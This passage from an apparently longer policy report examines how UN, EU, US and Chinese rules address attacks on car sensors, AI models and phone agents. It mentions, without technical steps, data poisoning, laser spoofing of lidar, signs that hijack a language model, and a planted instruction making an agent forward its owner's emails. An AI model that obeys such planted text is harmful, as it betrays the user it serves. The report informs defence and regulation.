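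The main international rule on car cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A maker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity from the development of a vehicle type until the last car of that type leaves the road. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect against them and test whether the protection works.

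An approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the maker's risk assessment omits the threats in the regulation's Annex 5. The table shows how Annex 5 covers the inputs from earlier sections.

| Input | Threat in Annex 5 | Protection listed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Spoofed messages | Check that messages are authentic and intact |
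| Sensors in general | Interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| A sensor's readings | Manipulation of what it collects, such as with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Internal network | Malicious messages | Consider ways to detect them |
| Supplied parts and software | Hardware or software built to enable an attack | Follow good development practice |
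| Training data | None | None |

The regulation therefore covers sensor manipulation but doesn't mention data poisoning. A poisoned model from a supplier might count as software built to enable an attack, though the text doesn't mention models.

Several of the listed protections don't fit the attacks. Access controls won't stop someone who aims a laser at a lidar, because that attack doesn't require remote access or a password. Comparing data from different sources is a better idea, but it is listed only for threats of falsified driving records, such as mileage, and only as something that "could" help. However, makers must also consider any other relevant risk, and must find another protection if the listed one isn't sufficient. A maker that knows about the published laser attacks therefore can't easily treat the list as complete.

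An expert from the engineering society SAE International objected to the entry on satellite signals, according to a January 2023 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. He accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence, but argued that the example shouldn't be listed until the technology was in wide use. The 2025 text still lists it. Galileo's authentication service now provides part of the solution.

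The required tests also leave much to the maker's discretion. The authority checks a sample of the measures the maker has documented, focusing on risks the maker rated as high. UNECE sets no standard attack, distance or lighting, and no maximum success rate for an attacker.

Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard, to rate these risks by combining the severity of the harm with the feasibility of the attack. As a simplified example, suppose a maker scores both from 1 to 4, multiplies them and acts on any result above 6. Hiding a pedestrian from the lidar would score 4 for harm. If the maker scores the attack's feasibility as 1, the result is 4 and the maker can accept the risk. After the laser test at 60 km/h, the maker might raise the feasibility to 2, which gives 8 and requires action. The standard doesn't prescribe which sensor attacks to test, so makers'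 judgements of feasibility largely determine which ones they test.

### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in October. Under the United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

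Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the January draft of the other set, a global technical regulation. The draft requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The system's maker must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and show that its simulations and track tests are credible. The maker must also report serious occurrences and equip its cars with a data recorder.

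These duties could produce some of the missing incident data, depending on what the recorder stores. Investigators would probably need the raw sensor readings, not just a note that the car braked for an obstacle.

The summary lists no test with manipulated sensors or poisoned training data. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, reports in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) that the new rules treat cybersecurity consistently with Regulation 155. If so, they would probably have the same gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a meeting report in which Japan's representative said the forum's drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria.

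How far these rules bind a maker depends on the country:

- **European Union.** Regulation 155 is compulsory, and fully automated vehicles must also meet European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026. The NIS Cooperation Group found that approval rules address many of the main risks but not all. It worries particularly about a supplier under pressure from a foreign government, which could hide malicious software in a car or send it in a normal update. Its recommendations are not binding.
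- **United States.** Makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the UN draft, but the United States can decline to adopt it. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes continued efforts to relieve carmakers of rules. A separate Commerce Department rule bans certain connected-car and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, which limits one supply route without testing the software.
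- **China.** A compulsory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and includes test methods. At the January meeting, China's representative also described a national rule on automated driving that is based on the UN draft but more detailed.

### Phones, robots and the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. These categories cover most of the attacks in the earlier sections, but the requirement applies directly to few of the products discussed.

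Under Article 2, most of the EU AI Act's duties don't apply directly to type-approved cars. The Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, Article 15 doesn't require carmakers to defend their training data.

An ordinary phone assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, although one that screens job applicants could be. Whether a robot counts as high-risk depends on its use and on which product law covers it. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which may power a phone agent, have separate duties that include adversarial testing, but these focus on large-scale risks.

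The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act covers phones and most connected robots, but not type-approved cars. From 11 December 2027, makers must limit a product's attack surface, test its security regularly and provide updates. They must also protect data and commands from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. A planted instruction that makes an agent forward its owner's emails seems to count as such manipulation, although the Act's security requirements mention neither prompt injection nor data poisoning. It is still unclear how authorities will apply these requirements to a model that follows text it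 should have ignored.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give authorities an initial warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Researchers' tests on their own phones don't count as exploitation, so these reports should eventually help separate real attacks from demonstrations. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation also requires robot makers to protect safety-related software and data from corruption.

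### How makers answer researchers

Researchers commonly warn makers before publishing. Phone makers have often responded with software changes, as Google did after the calendar attack and Apple did after the attack on its on-device model. In October 2025, Google also launched a reward programme for AI flaws, offering up to $30,000 for reports of attacks that make its products take harmful actions.

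Public answers about sensors are rarer. Sato's team warned 13 companies but mentions a response from only one. Mobileye told Ismail "we don't see it as an issue" when asked about the research on roadside signs that hijack a language model, but it gave no results from a test with such signs. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the same research "a wake-up call, not a crisis" and recommended letting other sensors override a mistaken reading of a sign.

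The responses may differ partly because some fixes cost more than others. Google can change how an assistant treats an email on its own servers, but a carmaker may have to replace a lidar in every car it has sold. A demonstration on a real product also puts more pressure on a company. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of a published demonstration in which two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

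Wang's team disclosed that one of the four cars it tested missed altered stop signs but didn't name the model, so that model's drivers can't know they are affected. Naming it would also have told attackers which car was vulnerable.

### Duties compared with exposed channels

The car rules are most specific about messages, networks and updates, where the car can check a signature, and least specific about light and laser pulses, which carry no signature and which an attacker can send without touching the car. For phones, text is the input that anyone can send, and the duty that best fits it doesn't start until December 2027.

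Regulators could require a standard set of sensor attacks at a fixed distance, speed and light level. Some of these tests would be cheap, since the stop-sign test needed only printed stickers and a parking structure. But makers might prepare only for those attacks, as several detectors in earlier sections performed well on the attacks used to train them. A safety case avoids this because the maker has to argue from all the evidence, but it also lets the maker choose which attacks to test. An authority could combine the two approaches by publishing some tests and keeping others secret until the car arrives for evaluation.
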